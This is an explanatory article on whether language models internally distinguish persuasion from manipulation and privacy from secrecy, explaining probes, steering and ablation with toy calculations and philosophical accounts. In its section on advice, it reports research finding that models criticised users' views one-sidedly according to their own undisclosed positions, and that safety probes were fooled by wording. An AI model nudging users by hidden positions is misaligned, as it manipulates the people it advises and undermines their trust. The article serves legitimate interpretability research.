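# Do language models keep near-synonymous but morally distinct concepts apart internally?

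## What does it mean for a model to keep two concepts apart?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. People now give these programs work that requires fine moral distinctions. For example, a charity might ask for a letter that persuades past donors to give again without manipulating them. Persuasion and manipulation both aim to change what a reader does, both can draw on emotion, and the two words appear in similar sentences. The model may well write a decent letter, but the letter alone wouldn't show whether the model computed something that tracks the difference between persuading and manipulating, or only avoided phrases like "last chance" that often come with manipulation. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks try to find out by examining the numbers a model computes as it produces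 each word.

Privacy and secrecy pose the same problem. Rough working definitions of the four concepts:

- Persuasion is trying to change someone's mind with reasons, evidence or appeals that the person can weigh.
- Manipulation is trying to change someone's mind or conduct by getting around that weighing, for instance with false urgency or induced guilt.
- Privacy is a person's claim to decide who learns about their own life.
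- Secrecy is the deliberate hiding of information, whoever it concerns and whether or not others have a right to it.

Philosophers dispute all four, but the definitions are enough to classify clear cases. A patient who doesn't tell her employer about a diagnosis is keeping it private, while a manufacturer that hides a failed safety test is keeping it secret.

### From text to directions

A model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B, the Meta model that Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated, has 32 layers and carries 4,096 numbers per token. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward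 part, which works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their output to the list instead of replacing it:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

This running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

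An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, concepts correspond to directions in that space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing an activation $h$ as a sum of vectors, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, one for each concept present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a bank of sliders, each of which the model sets higher or lower as it processes a text. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that are often grouped under the hypothesis's name: that the model stores concepts linearly, and that a linear calculation can read them back out.

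In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect evidence for and against the hypothesis. The strong version, that every concept has a direction, is false. Some models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that some concepts have directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any concept without one can be treated as an exception. The survey proposes tying each claim to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. The claim "language models have a direction for manipulation" is not yet testable, because it specifies only the concept.

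The survey lists persuasion and sycophancy among the concepts for which researchers have reported directions, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. A persuasion direction alone doesn't show that a model distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, because a direction for "trying to influence someone" could pass many of the same tests.

### Finding a direction, in numbers

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and six short texts gave these values at one layer:

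| Kind of text | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Persuasive | (5, 3) and (5, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Manipulative | (4, 4) and (4, 6) | (4, 5) |

The simplest way to get a concept direction is to take the *difference in means*, which is the average activation on texts that show the concept minus the average on contrasting texts. With neutral texts as the contrast, the direction for persuasion is (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3) and the direction for manipulation is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4).

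*Cosine similarity* measures how far two directions agree. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4}{5 \times 5} = 0.96$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In this toy model, the directions for persuasion and manipulation are almost the same, presumably because both kinds of text, unlike neutral prose, are meant to influence the reader.

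The direction depends heavily on the choice of contrast. Subtracting the persuasive average from the manipulative one gives a "manipulation direction" of (−1, 1), whose cosine with the earlier (3, 4) is only 0.14. For this reason, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, define each direction by a concept and a named opposite. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 such pairs, with 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, and took the difference in means. They warn that a direction for calm computed against the average of many other emotions mostly follows a general pleasant–unpleasant axis and misses what separates calm from anxious.

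A *probe* finds a direction by training. It scores an activation as $s = w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum plus a constant. A logistic function converts the score into a probability, here the probability that the text is manipulative. Training changes only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights start at zero, so every text gets a probability of 0.5. Each step shifts them to raise the probability for manipulative texts and lower it for persuasive ones.

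On the four influencing texts, with a step size of one, the first training step gives weights of (−1, 1), which is exactly the difference in means. The persuasive texts then score −2 and 0 and the manipulative ones 0 and 2, so (5, 5) and (4, 4) are tied. The second step moves the weights to about (−1.6, 0.9) and breaks the tie. With enough further training, the weights approach the direction (−1, 0), which uses only the first number. That number is enough to separate the texts (5 for persuasive, 4 for manipulative), while the second varies a lot within each kind. The two methods therefore give different directions for the same four texts, with a cosine of only 0.71 between them.

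*AUROC* summarises how well such scores sort texts. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The difference in means ranks three of the four pairs correctly and ties on the other, for an AUROC of 0.875. The trained probe ranks all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

These quantities should be applied to real models with some caution. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a difference in means and a probe are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The difference in means is a displacement that can be added to an activation, while the probe is a rule for computing a score from one. If the second number of every activation doubled, the second entry of the displacement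 would also double, but the probe's second weight would have to halve to keep the scores the same.

Stretching the space unevenly can also change cosine similarity, though rotating it or rescaling it uniformly does not. Stretching the toy space sevenfold along the line from the persuasive average to the manipulative one lowers the cosine from 0.96 to 0, although a probe could sort the texts exactly as well as before. Low cosines are also common in high dimensions: two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016. Yao and colleagues note that near-right angles can therefore arise even if the model has learned no distinction.

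### Changing a model along a direction

A probe only reads. To find out what a direction does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with a negative value pushing away from the concept. *Ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

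$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

If the activation for the charity's letter sits at the persuasive average, (5, 4), subtracting (3, 4) to steer away from manipulation moves it to (2, 0). Its component along the persuasion direction drops from 6.4 to 1.6, barely above the 1.4 of neutral text, so the letter probably no longer persuades anyone. Ablating the manipulation direction instead moves the activation to about (1.3, −1.0), which is below neutral on persuasion and in a region where no text in the example lies. Ablation can cause this second problem in real models too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that an ablated activation isn't guaranteed to land anywhere meaningful, and reports one model whose output became nonsense.

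Subtracting the other contrast, the direction (−1, 1) from persuasion to manipulation, works better. It moves a manipulative text's activation from (4, 5) to (5, 4), exactly the persuasive average. Whether the result is this clean in a real model depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation.

### Three grades of separation

"The model keeps the two concepts apart" can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength:

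1. *Decodability*: a probe can tell from the activations which of the two concepts a text shows.
2. *Distinct directions*: measured against the same contrast, the two concepts have directions that agree clearly less than two separate estimates for one concept would.
3. *Separate control*: an intervention can change one concept in the model's behaviour and leave the other as it was.

Decodability is the easiest to establish, but a probe can fail even when the model has the information. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a white or a black piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%, because the model represented pieces by whose they were rather than by color. A probe for manipulation might fail for the same reason if the model distinguishes kinds of influence differently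 from the researcher.

Two concepts can be decodable without having distinct directions. If the manipulative average in the toy model moved to (9, 7), then measured from neutral, persuasion would be (4, 3) and manipulation would be (8, 6), exactly twice as far in the same direction. The cosine between them would be 1, yet a probe with a threshold partway along that line could separate them perfectly. Such a model would in effect represent manipulation as strong persuasion. It would correctly classify crude pressure as manipulation, but it would misclassify gentle manipulation as persuasion and forceful, honest advocacy as manipulation.

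Estimating a direction reliably also takes more data than building a classifier that works. With only eight stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues got a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions extracted independently for the same pair had a cosine similarity of just 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity to between 0.91 and 0.93. So if someone builds persuasion and manipulation directions from a handful of texts each and finds a cosine of 0.45, two independently built persuasion directions might have about the same cosine. In the same experiments, directions needed more data to stabilize when the two sides of a pair used similar words, which is the situation with near-synonyms.

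Distinct directions don't guarantee separate control. Suppose the first number represents only persuasion and the second only manipulation, so that the cosine between their directions is 0. If the first number exceeds 2, a later layer adds the excess to the second. A mildly persuasive text at (1, 0) passes through unchanged. Steering it four units along persuasion moves it to (5, 0), which the later layer turns into (5, 3), so steering only persuasion has also increased manipulation. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found this kind of dependence in real networks in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Removing one of two directions at right angles changed how strongly the other showed up in later layers. Distinct directions can also control the same behavior. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along geometrically different directions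 for declining a request produced similar refusal rates, and the choice of direction mainly altered how the model phrased the refusal.

Separate control can also fail because the intervention does nothing. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation, meaning that the information becomes readable, from its *use*, meaning that the model's output depends on it. Several recent experiments found a gap between the two. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), probes recovered which of two events causes the other, but the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout of truth was perfect, but adding that direction in small amounts produced no ordered change in behaviour. That test could only have detected an increase, since the model's rate of truthful answers was already zero. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured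 the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. The angle was near 0 degrees for output format but about 83 degrees for hallucination, where the model makes things up.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain much of this gap. They write the effect of a small push along a direction as a product of three factors:

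- capacity, or how much the model's output responds to movement in that direction at all;
- responsiveness, or how much room the context leaves for words that express the concept to gain probability;
- alignment, or how far the push favours those words over unrelated ones.

The factors multiply, so one low value is enough to undermine the steering effect. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84%, low responsiveness cut it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept. The output was sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, around 1% of the dimensions available. When Shafran and Geva confined probes to these directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118% depending on the model, while classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore rely partly on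 information that the rest of the network hardly uses, and a probe that distinguishes persuasion from manipulation could do the same. The sensitive directions also varied with the context, so a successful steering test in one kind of conversation is weak evidence about another.

### Merging and splitting

One way a model can go wrong is by *merging* concepts that differ, such as using one representation of "influencing people" for both honest appeals and guilt trips. A filter built on that representation would block honest charity letters or let manipulative ones through, depending on its threshold.

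A model can also split one concept by its wording. Suppose the model represents manipulation in formal business letters along the direction (3, 4) and manipulation in teenagers' text messages along (4, −3). The cosine between these directions is 0, so a probe built on one would not detect the other, though the two are morally the same.

How much a concept splits into different directions depends on what varies. Braun built steering directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found them clearly distinct, although they worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Scherbakov and colleagues found smaller differences when they kept the stories fixed and changed only the format around them, with average cosines of roughly 0.90 to 0.98. When a different language model wrote the stories, the cosine fell to about 0.87, but the AUROC stayed at 0.993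 or higher. A direction can therefore shift with writing style even when classification is nearly perfect.

A model can also appear to separate two concepts when it has only split one concept by some other feature of the texts, such as genre. If a researcher's persuasive texts all come from newspaper columns and the manipulative ones all come from chat logs, the two directions will differ even in a model that has merged the concepts completely. A low cosine between persuasion and manipulation therefore needs to be compared with the cosine between two directions for manipulation alone, one from columns and one from chats. If that cosine is just as low, the model may have distinguished only the genres.

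## Do models distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and privacy from secrecy?

To test whether a model distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, researchers need texts they can confidently label as one or the other. Labeling them is hard because philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. They also disagree about whether privacy is just secrecy about oneself.

### Four accounts of manipulation

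The working definition given earlier, that manipulation gets around a person's weighing of reasons, is one of several accounts on which manipulation *bypasses reason*. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the idea is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it excludes almost every everyday tactic, including guilt trips, because the person can still deliberate. Extending it to every non-rational influence makes it too broad, since graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulation.

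*Hidden influence* is a narrower version. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Other philosophers require only that the intention be hidden, so the target may notice the influence but not what the manipulator wants.

On the *trickery* account, a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or too much attention to something that hardly matters. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues against it. The account's supporters disagree about whether the mental state must really be faulty or only faulty in the manipulator's opinion. A fundraiser who sincerely believes a false rumour about a famine and repeats it to donors manipulates them on the first version but not on the second.

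The *pressure* account places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. The manipulator attaches a bad consequence to refusing, but not one so bad that nobody could reasonably refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will clearly be upset otherwise. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several.

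These accounts disagree about ordinary cases. Only the pressure account counts a teenager's nagging for a new phone as manipulation, because the parent knows what the teenager is doing and why, and needn't form any false belief. Knowing that fewer patients would agree to an operation if told that 10% die, a surgeon might say that 90% survive. This wording puts no pressure on anyone, but few patients would notice its effect on their decision.

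| Tactic | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone doubt their own judgement (gaslighting) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inducing undeserved guilt | Usually not | Yes | Sometimes |
| Nagging | No | No | Yes |
| Quoting the survival rate to win consent | Yes | Only if it leaves a faulty belief or feeling | No |

Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clear examples to a greater or lesser degree, with no sharp boundary.

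Because manipulation can be defined as trickery or as pressure, a search for a single manipulation direction can blend two concepts. Suppose a model represents trickery along (1, 0) and pressure along (0, 1), both measured from neutral text. A researcher who averages over an equal mix of the two gets (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. This direction matches neither concept closely, even though the model represents both clearly. A probe trained only on trickery might also miss nagging, which would be a mistake if manipulation is defined as pressure but correct if it is defined as trickery.

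### Is privacy a kind of secrecy?

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982) that people often confuse privacy with secrecy. She defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from reaching someone, according to a passage Richard Lee quotes in *Bok*. She defines privacy as protection from unwanted access by others, which includes physical access and attention as well as access to information. A stranger who stares through a window invades someone's privacy even if the stranger learns nothing.

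Bok thinks that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does, and that people need some control over secrecy to plan, act and keep a sense of who they are (another passage in Lee's excerpts). A surprise party, for example, is a harmless secret. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, argues that states may still be entitled to secrecy. A model therefore can't separate privacy from secrecy just by sorting acceptable from unacceptable conduct.

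In *Secrets and Privacy*, Dentith (2023) proposes two other differences. Privacy concerns personal matters, while a secret can be about anything. Privacy is also mostly passive, since keeping quiet is often enough, whereas secrecy requires active concealment. Experts still label cases differently. The philosopher David Matheson gives two examples of privacy within a marriage: how much cream he takes in his coffee at the office, and his plan to surprise his wife with a gift. Dentith classifies both as secrets.

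The two can also occur together. Dentith's example is someone who regards their gender identity as private but, under an oppressive regime, must also actively hide it from the authorities. This causes trouble for the difference-in-means method. Let the first number in an activation be 1 if the information is personal, and the second be 1 if someone actively conceals it:

| Case | Activation | Score along (−1, 1) |
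|---|---|---|
| Patient who doesn't mention a diagnosis | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Manufacturer that hides a failed safety test | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Person who hides their gender identity from the authorities | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Published bus timetable | (0, 0) | 0 |

Subtracting the private case from the secret one gives the direction (−1, 1). The hidden gender identity and the bus timetable get the same score along that direction. Using a separate probe for each concept would avoid this problem.

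Usage also varies between writers. The essay *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* uses "privacy" to mean secrecy, specifically an interest in concealing one's personal information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on privacy lists further senses, including solitude and a sphere outside government. A direction built from sentences containing the word "privacy" would average over all these senses.

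### What would a model have to track?

Words like "cruel" and "brave" express what philosophers call *thick concepts*, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling someone brave describes how they face danger and also praises them. Thin concepts like "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe very little.

In ordinary speech, "manipulation" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. But scientists manipulate variables, and the psychologist David Buss uses the word roughly as a synonym for influence. A few definitions make manipulation wrong by definition, as "murder" means wrongful killing. Most philosophers instead identify manipulation by facts that could explain why it is wrong, and they accept that it is sometimes justified, as when an interrogator plays on a terrorist's guilt to find a bomb. If a model's "manipulation direction" actually tracked blame, the model would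 probably misclassify the interrogator's tactic as persuasion, and it might misclassify a fair and open argument for a cruel policy as manipulation.

To distinguish privacy from secrecy, a model has to represent facts about the situation. A patient who writes "I haven't told anyone at work about the test results" about her own diagnosis is keeping something private, while an engineer who writes the same sentence about brakes that failed a safety test is keeping a secret from people who ought to know. The word "results" enters the model as the same list of numbers both times, so any difference in its activation has to come from the surrounding text, through attention.

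Whether someone ought to know a piece of information depends on the information, the person it concerns and the audience. *Privacy As Information Management* (Margulis, 1979) limits privacy to information that a person believes they have a legitimate claim to. The claim can be shared, and a person can keep it after disclosing the information. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness may still object if the doctor tells an employer. The same sentence could report the illness both times, but the listener and whether the patient has consented would differ.

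Consent matters for manipulation too, since people who buy tickets to a magic show have agreed to some misdirection. Intent is harder to see in a text. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate to steer the patient says the same words as a surgeon who reads the figure from a leaflet without thinking about its effect. Unless the context shows why the surgeon quoted the figure, even a model with a perfect concept of manipulation couldn't tell the two cases apart.

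### Probes trained on persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, had GPT-4o write dialogues in which one speaker tries to persuade another. They ran these through Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, and trained probes on its activations at layer 26, using roughly 100 examples per class. They trained one probe to detect whether the persuasion succeeded and another to detect whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Five more were for the target's personality, one for each of the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism.

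The researchers tested the probes on two other collections. DailyPersuasion contains dialogues between GPT-based agents, typically ten turns long. PersuasionForGood contains conversations, averaging 20 turns, in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. Most persuasion attempts in both collections succeeded, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate more unsuccessful conversations. Refusals written by a model may be more explicit than human ones, which could make the task easier.

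On the dialogues between agents, the success probe reached an AUROC of 1 at the second-to-last turn, about when the target decides. On the charity conversations, its AUROC peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually say whether they will donate, and was lower during the greetings and goodbyes. Asking Llama directly whether the target had been persuaded produced peaks at almost the same turns.

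In one conversation, the success probe's score dropped sharply when the target wrote "I just can't see doing that," then jumped near the end, when the speakers wished each other a nice day. Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the probe detected the refusal but wrongly scored the later friendliness as persuasion. Agreement and a pleasant tone usually occur together, so a probe trained on whether people agreed can easily learn to detect both.

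The strategy results are harder to interpret because the labels are unreliable. GPT-4 and a human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore didn't score the probe against human labels. They measured how closely its overall mix of strategies matched GPT-4.1 Nano's. On most turns the probe came closer than Llama did when asked directly, and both identified appeals to credibility as the most common strategy. A matching mix doesn't guarantee that the probe classified individual turns correctly. In one conversation it gave credibility a moderately high probability before the persuader had clearly appealed to it.

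Personality was harder still, and no method was best for every trait. Scores for low agreeableness or high neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 flagged a large share of the people who would not be persuaded, with few false positives. Scores for high agreeableness or low neuroticism did poorly at identifying the people who would be persuaded.

None of these probes tests whether a model distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Suppose one charity fundraiser describes a real child whom the charity helped, and another invents a dying child. Both targets are moved and donate. The success probe should give both conversations a high score, the strategy probe should classify both as emotional appeals, and the personality scores could be the same if the targets are similar people. The second conversation is manipulative because the child is invented, but no label in the training data records whether the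 persuader's claims are true.

The personality and strategy probes do measure things relevant to the philosopher Joel Rudinow's definition of manipulation, which is influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Jaipersaud and colleagues found that, in both collections, emotional appeals were more common with targets whom the probes scored as extraverted. But this might be because extraverts draw more emotional conversation out of people. An emotional appeal plays on a weakness, in Rudinow's sense, only if the persuader chooses it because of that weakness. Jaipersaud and colleagues also advise caution about the correlation because extraversion is hard to predict from text. They suggest manipulation as a subject for future probes.

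### Advice from a model with a side

In that experiment, Llama only read other speakers' conversations. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied influence by the models themselves. They gave six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and the authority of AI systems. They first made each model choose a side six times per question and treated its usual choice as the model's own position. They stress that this shows only how the model behaves under that prompt and doesn't establish a belief.

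In fresh conversations, they then asked each model to argue for a given side, to help someone think through a question they had been asked, or to advise someone facing the decision. In the last two cases, the user mentioned leaning towards one side. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that supported the model's own side. If $s_w$ is the score when the user leans with the model and $s_a$ the score when the user leans against it, then

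$$m = \frac{s_w + s_a}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_w - s_a}{2}$$

$m$ measures how much the model's own position affects its score, and $d$ measures how much the user's request does. Grok 4.6 rejected cancelling student debt whether the user leaned against it or for it. It scored 4 both times, so $m$ is 4 and $d$ is 0 for those replies. A model that always took the user's side would score 4 and −4, so $m$ would be 0 and $d$ would be 4.

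When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, with an average $d$ of 3.87 and an $m$ near zero. They differed much more when the user wanted help thinking. On public policy, Grok had an $m$ of 1.52 and a $d$ of 1.41, while Ministral 14B had an $m$ of 0.30 and a $d$ of 3.04. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies.

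Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether the models said they had a view. Across all the questions, when users wanted help thinking, the models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if the user leaned against the model's side and in 16% if the user leaned with it. Of the critical replies, 85% never stated a view as the model's own. Nearly every reply in the arguing condition stated such a view, but the prompt there asked for a first-person argument from someone who holds the position, so that result mainly confirms that the classifiers could recognize a stated view.

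Three of the models are open-weight, so researchers can examine their activations. Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on these activations to predict whether the side in the prompt matched the one the model had picked when forced to choose. On policy questions, a probe recovered Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though the model's replies mostly took the user's side. Probes trained on one kind of request worked on the others, and probes trained on some subjects worked on new ones. The probes' directions were similar across kinds of request but differed across subjects. The model may therefore represent agreement about debt relief and agreement about software along different directions, much as a model can represent one moral concept differently in different genres.

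To test whether this information affects the replies, the researchers took the difference in means between agreeing and disagreeing prompts and used it to steer against the model's own side at two layers. The steering strength was $\alpha = -y\,k\,\Delta$, where $k$ is a multiplier they chose, $\Delta$ is the distance between the two means, and $y$ is 1 when the model agrees with the user and −1 when it doesn't. With $k = 3$, Qwen3.8-27B went from supporting its own side (1.29) to opposing it (−1.76). Ministral's replies also reversed, but the researchers had to exclude about half of them as garbled. At half the strength, 96% of Ministral's replies were usable, and they shifted in the same direction. Muse's replies barely changed.

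A random direction of the same size produced no comparable change. Ablating the agreement direction also had no comparable effect, perhaps because the model stores the information in several places. A direction can affect a model's advice but have little effect on its advocacy. When the models were only arguing an assigned side, they still argued it at nearly full strength under steering, although Qwen's $m$ rose from 0.03 to 0.50.

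Whether the undisclosed criticism is manipulation depends on the account of manipulation. The user can read the criticism, so the influence isn't strictly hidden, but the user doesn't learn that its direction depends partly on the side the model picks for itself. That resembles a hidden intention, if language models have intentions. On the trickery account, the reply is manipulative if it is meant to leave the user with a false impression, for example that the advice is neutral. The pressure account gives little reason to call the reply manipulative, because the user can disagree without penalty.

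The probe doesn't settle the question, because its labels record only agreement with the user. An adviser who disagrees openly would probably get the same score as one who hides the disagreement. A closer test would compare critical replies that state the model's view with critical replies that don't. Claude Sonnet 5 stated its view in 42% of its critical replies, so it could supply both kinds, but outside researchers can't access its activations. The open-weight models stated theirs in at most 8% of critical replies, and Muse in none.

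### Withholding and having nothing to tell

The same experiment also bears on secrecy, though less directly. Sonnet's and Muse's replies to policy questions looked almost identical, because both usually gave no verdict. When forced to choose, however, Muse gave strong answers to 73% of the questions and Sonnet to only 4%. The replies alone would not have shown that Muse had positions to withhold and Sonnet mostly did not.

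Even Muse's silence isn't clearly secrecy. Dentith distinguishes hiding a view, which requires active concealment, from merely not volunteering it, and nobody in these conversations asked Muse for its view. A model would come closer to keeping a secret if it denied having a view after consistently choosing a side in other conversations. Pradhan and colleagues argue that models should disclose a position that shapes their advice, in effect claiming that the user is entitled to know it.

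All of this concerns what a model discloses about itself. A model could withhold its own view in every conversation without representing the difference between a patient's privacy and a manufacturer's secrecy. The 1,036 concept directions that Scherbakov and colleagues built include a group of concealment concepts, but concealment could cover both cases, so the group alone doesn't show that a model distinguishes them.

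Asking a model to label cases tests what it knows, but not how it stores that knowledge. A model might label textbook cases correctly because it has learned which answers usually accompany which scenarios. Its mistakes are also hard to interpret, because philosophers disagree about these concepts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how language models often settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. It cites findings that different models apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech" when moderating content.

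A model that labels nagging as persuasion rather than manipulation may have merged the two concepts, or it may be applying the hidden-influence account. Its answers about other tactics can help distinguish these explanations. If it applies that account consistently, it should classify gaslighting and the surgeon's choice of statistic as manipulation, but not an obvious guilt trip. If its answers change when the same tactic is worded differently, it probably isn't applying any account.

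## How can a test tell a moral difference from a difference in wording?

Wording can affect a probe's results as well as a model's answers. Texts about manipulation tend to contain words like "guilt", "trick" and "secretly", while texts about persuasion tend to contain words like "reasons" and "convinced". Because activations carry plenty of information about which words a text contains, a probe can sort the texts by vocabulary, with an AUROC near 1, without picking up anything about how one person influenced another.

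*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful requests can respond to wording rather than harm. The study trained probes on seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and accuracy exceeded 98% on new requests from the same datasets. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful requests to be harmless but kept their sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On one set of these rewrites, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B still flagged about four in five as harmful. When GPT-4o put the same harmless requests into a different style, the probe's accuracy went back up to 96%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running computer program).

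A probe can also learn which dataset a text came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy. After they subtracted everything predictable from each problem's source and format, accuracy fell to chance, and they conclude that the probe had detected only format. But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so subtracting the source also subtracted the average difference between the types. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the types separately. When two properties always occur together in the texts, no later calculation can show which one the probe used, so the test needs texts in which they occur separately.

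### Matched texts and a words-only baseline

One safeguard is to write pairs of texts that differ as little as possible. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) started with pairs like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Only one word differs, but that word alone is enough to tell which sentence describes a wrong. A second set of 200 pairs kept the action the same and changed milder words whose moral significance depends on the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him.

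Researchers can measure how well words alone separate the two concepts by training a simple classifier on word counts, without any activations. On the milder pairs, this classifier reached 63% accuracy, so the wording still held some cues despite careful matching. A probe has to beat 63%, not 50%, before its score suggests anything beyond vocabulary. In the experiments on harmful requests, classifiers that used only words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the probes could do little better. Similar scores don't prove that a probe relies on words, but the results on the rewritten requests showed that these probes did.

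Reblitz-Richardson also tracked when a probe could first detect each distinction during the training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The one-word pairs were detectable after about 1,000 training steps and the context-dependent ones after about 5,000. Testing the probe only on the one-word pairs would have made the model's moral distinctions seem to appear earlier than they did.

It's possible to write pairs for manipulation in which counting words is useless:

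- The offer ended on Friday. The agent said it ended on Friday.
- The offer ended on Sunday. The agent said it ended on Friday.

If half the pairs swap "Friday" and "Sunday", each word occurs equally often in honest and dishonest texts, and a linear classifier on word counts can do no better than chance. A probe that passes this test may still track lies rather than manipulation, just as a probe for sincere agreement may track whether the user's claim is true. Scherbakov and colleagues instead masked words in the stories for their 1,036 concept pairs.

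### What shuffled labels can rule out

A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict those labels. Since the random labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorizing words.

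A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network. The probes did equally well on grammar, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned nearly any labelling. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the random task it always has the same label, so the best strategy there is to memorize each word's label.

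For near-synonyms, the bigger weakness is that ordinary label shuffling doesn't show whether a probe relies on a single word. Suppose 100 texts are manipulative and 100 are persuasive. The word "manipulate" appears in 90 of the manipulative texts and 10 of the persuasive ones, so a probe that detects only this word is right 90% of the time. If researchers shuffle all 200 labels, the word no longer predicts the label, and accuracy drops to about 50%. The probe's selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies, would be about 40 points and could wrongly suggest that the probe detects more than the word.

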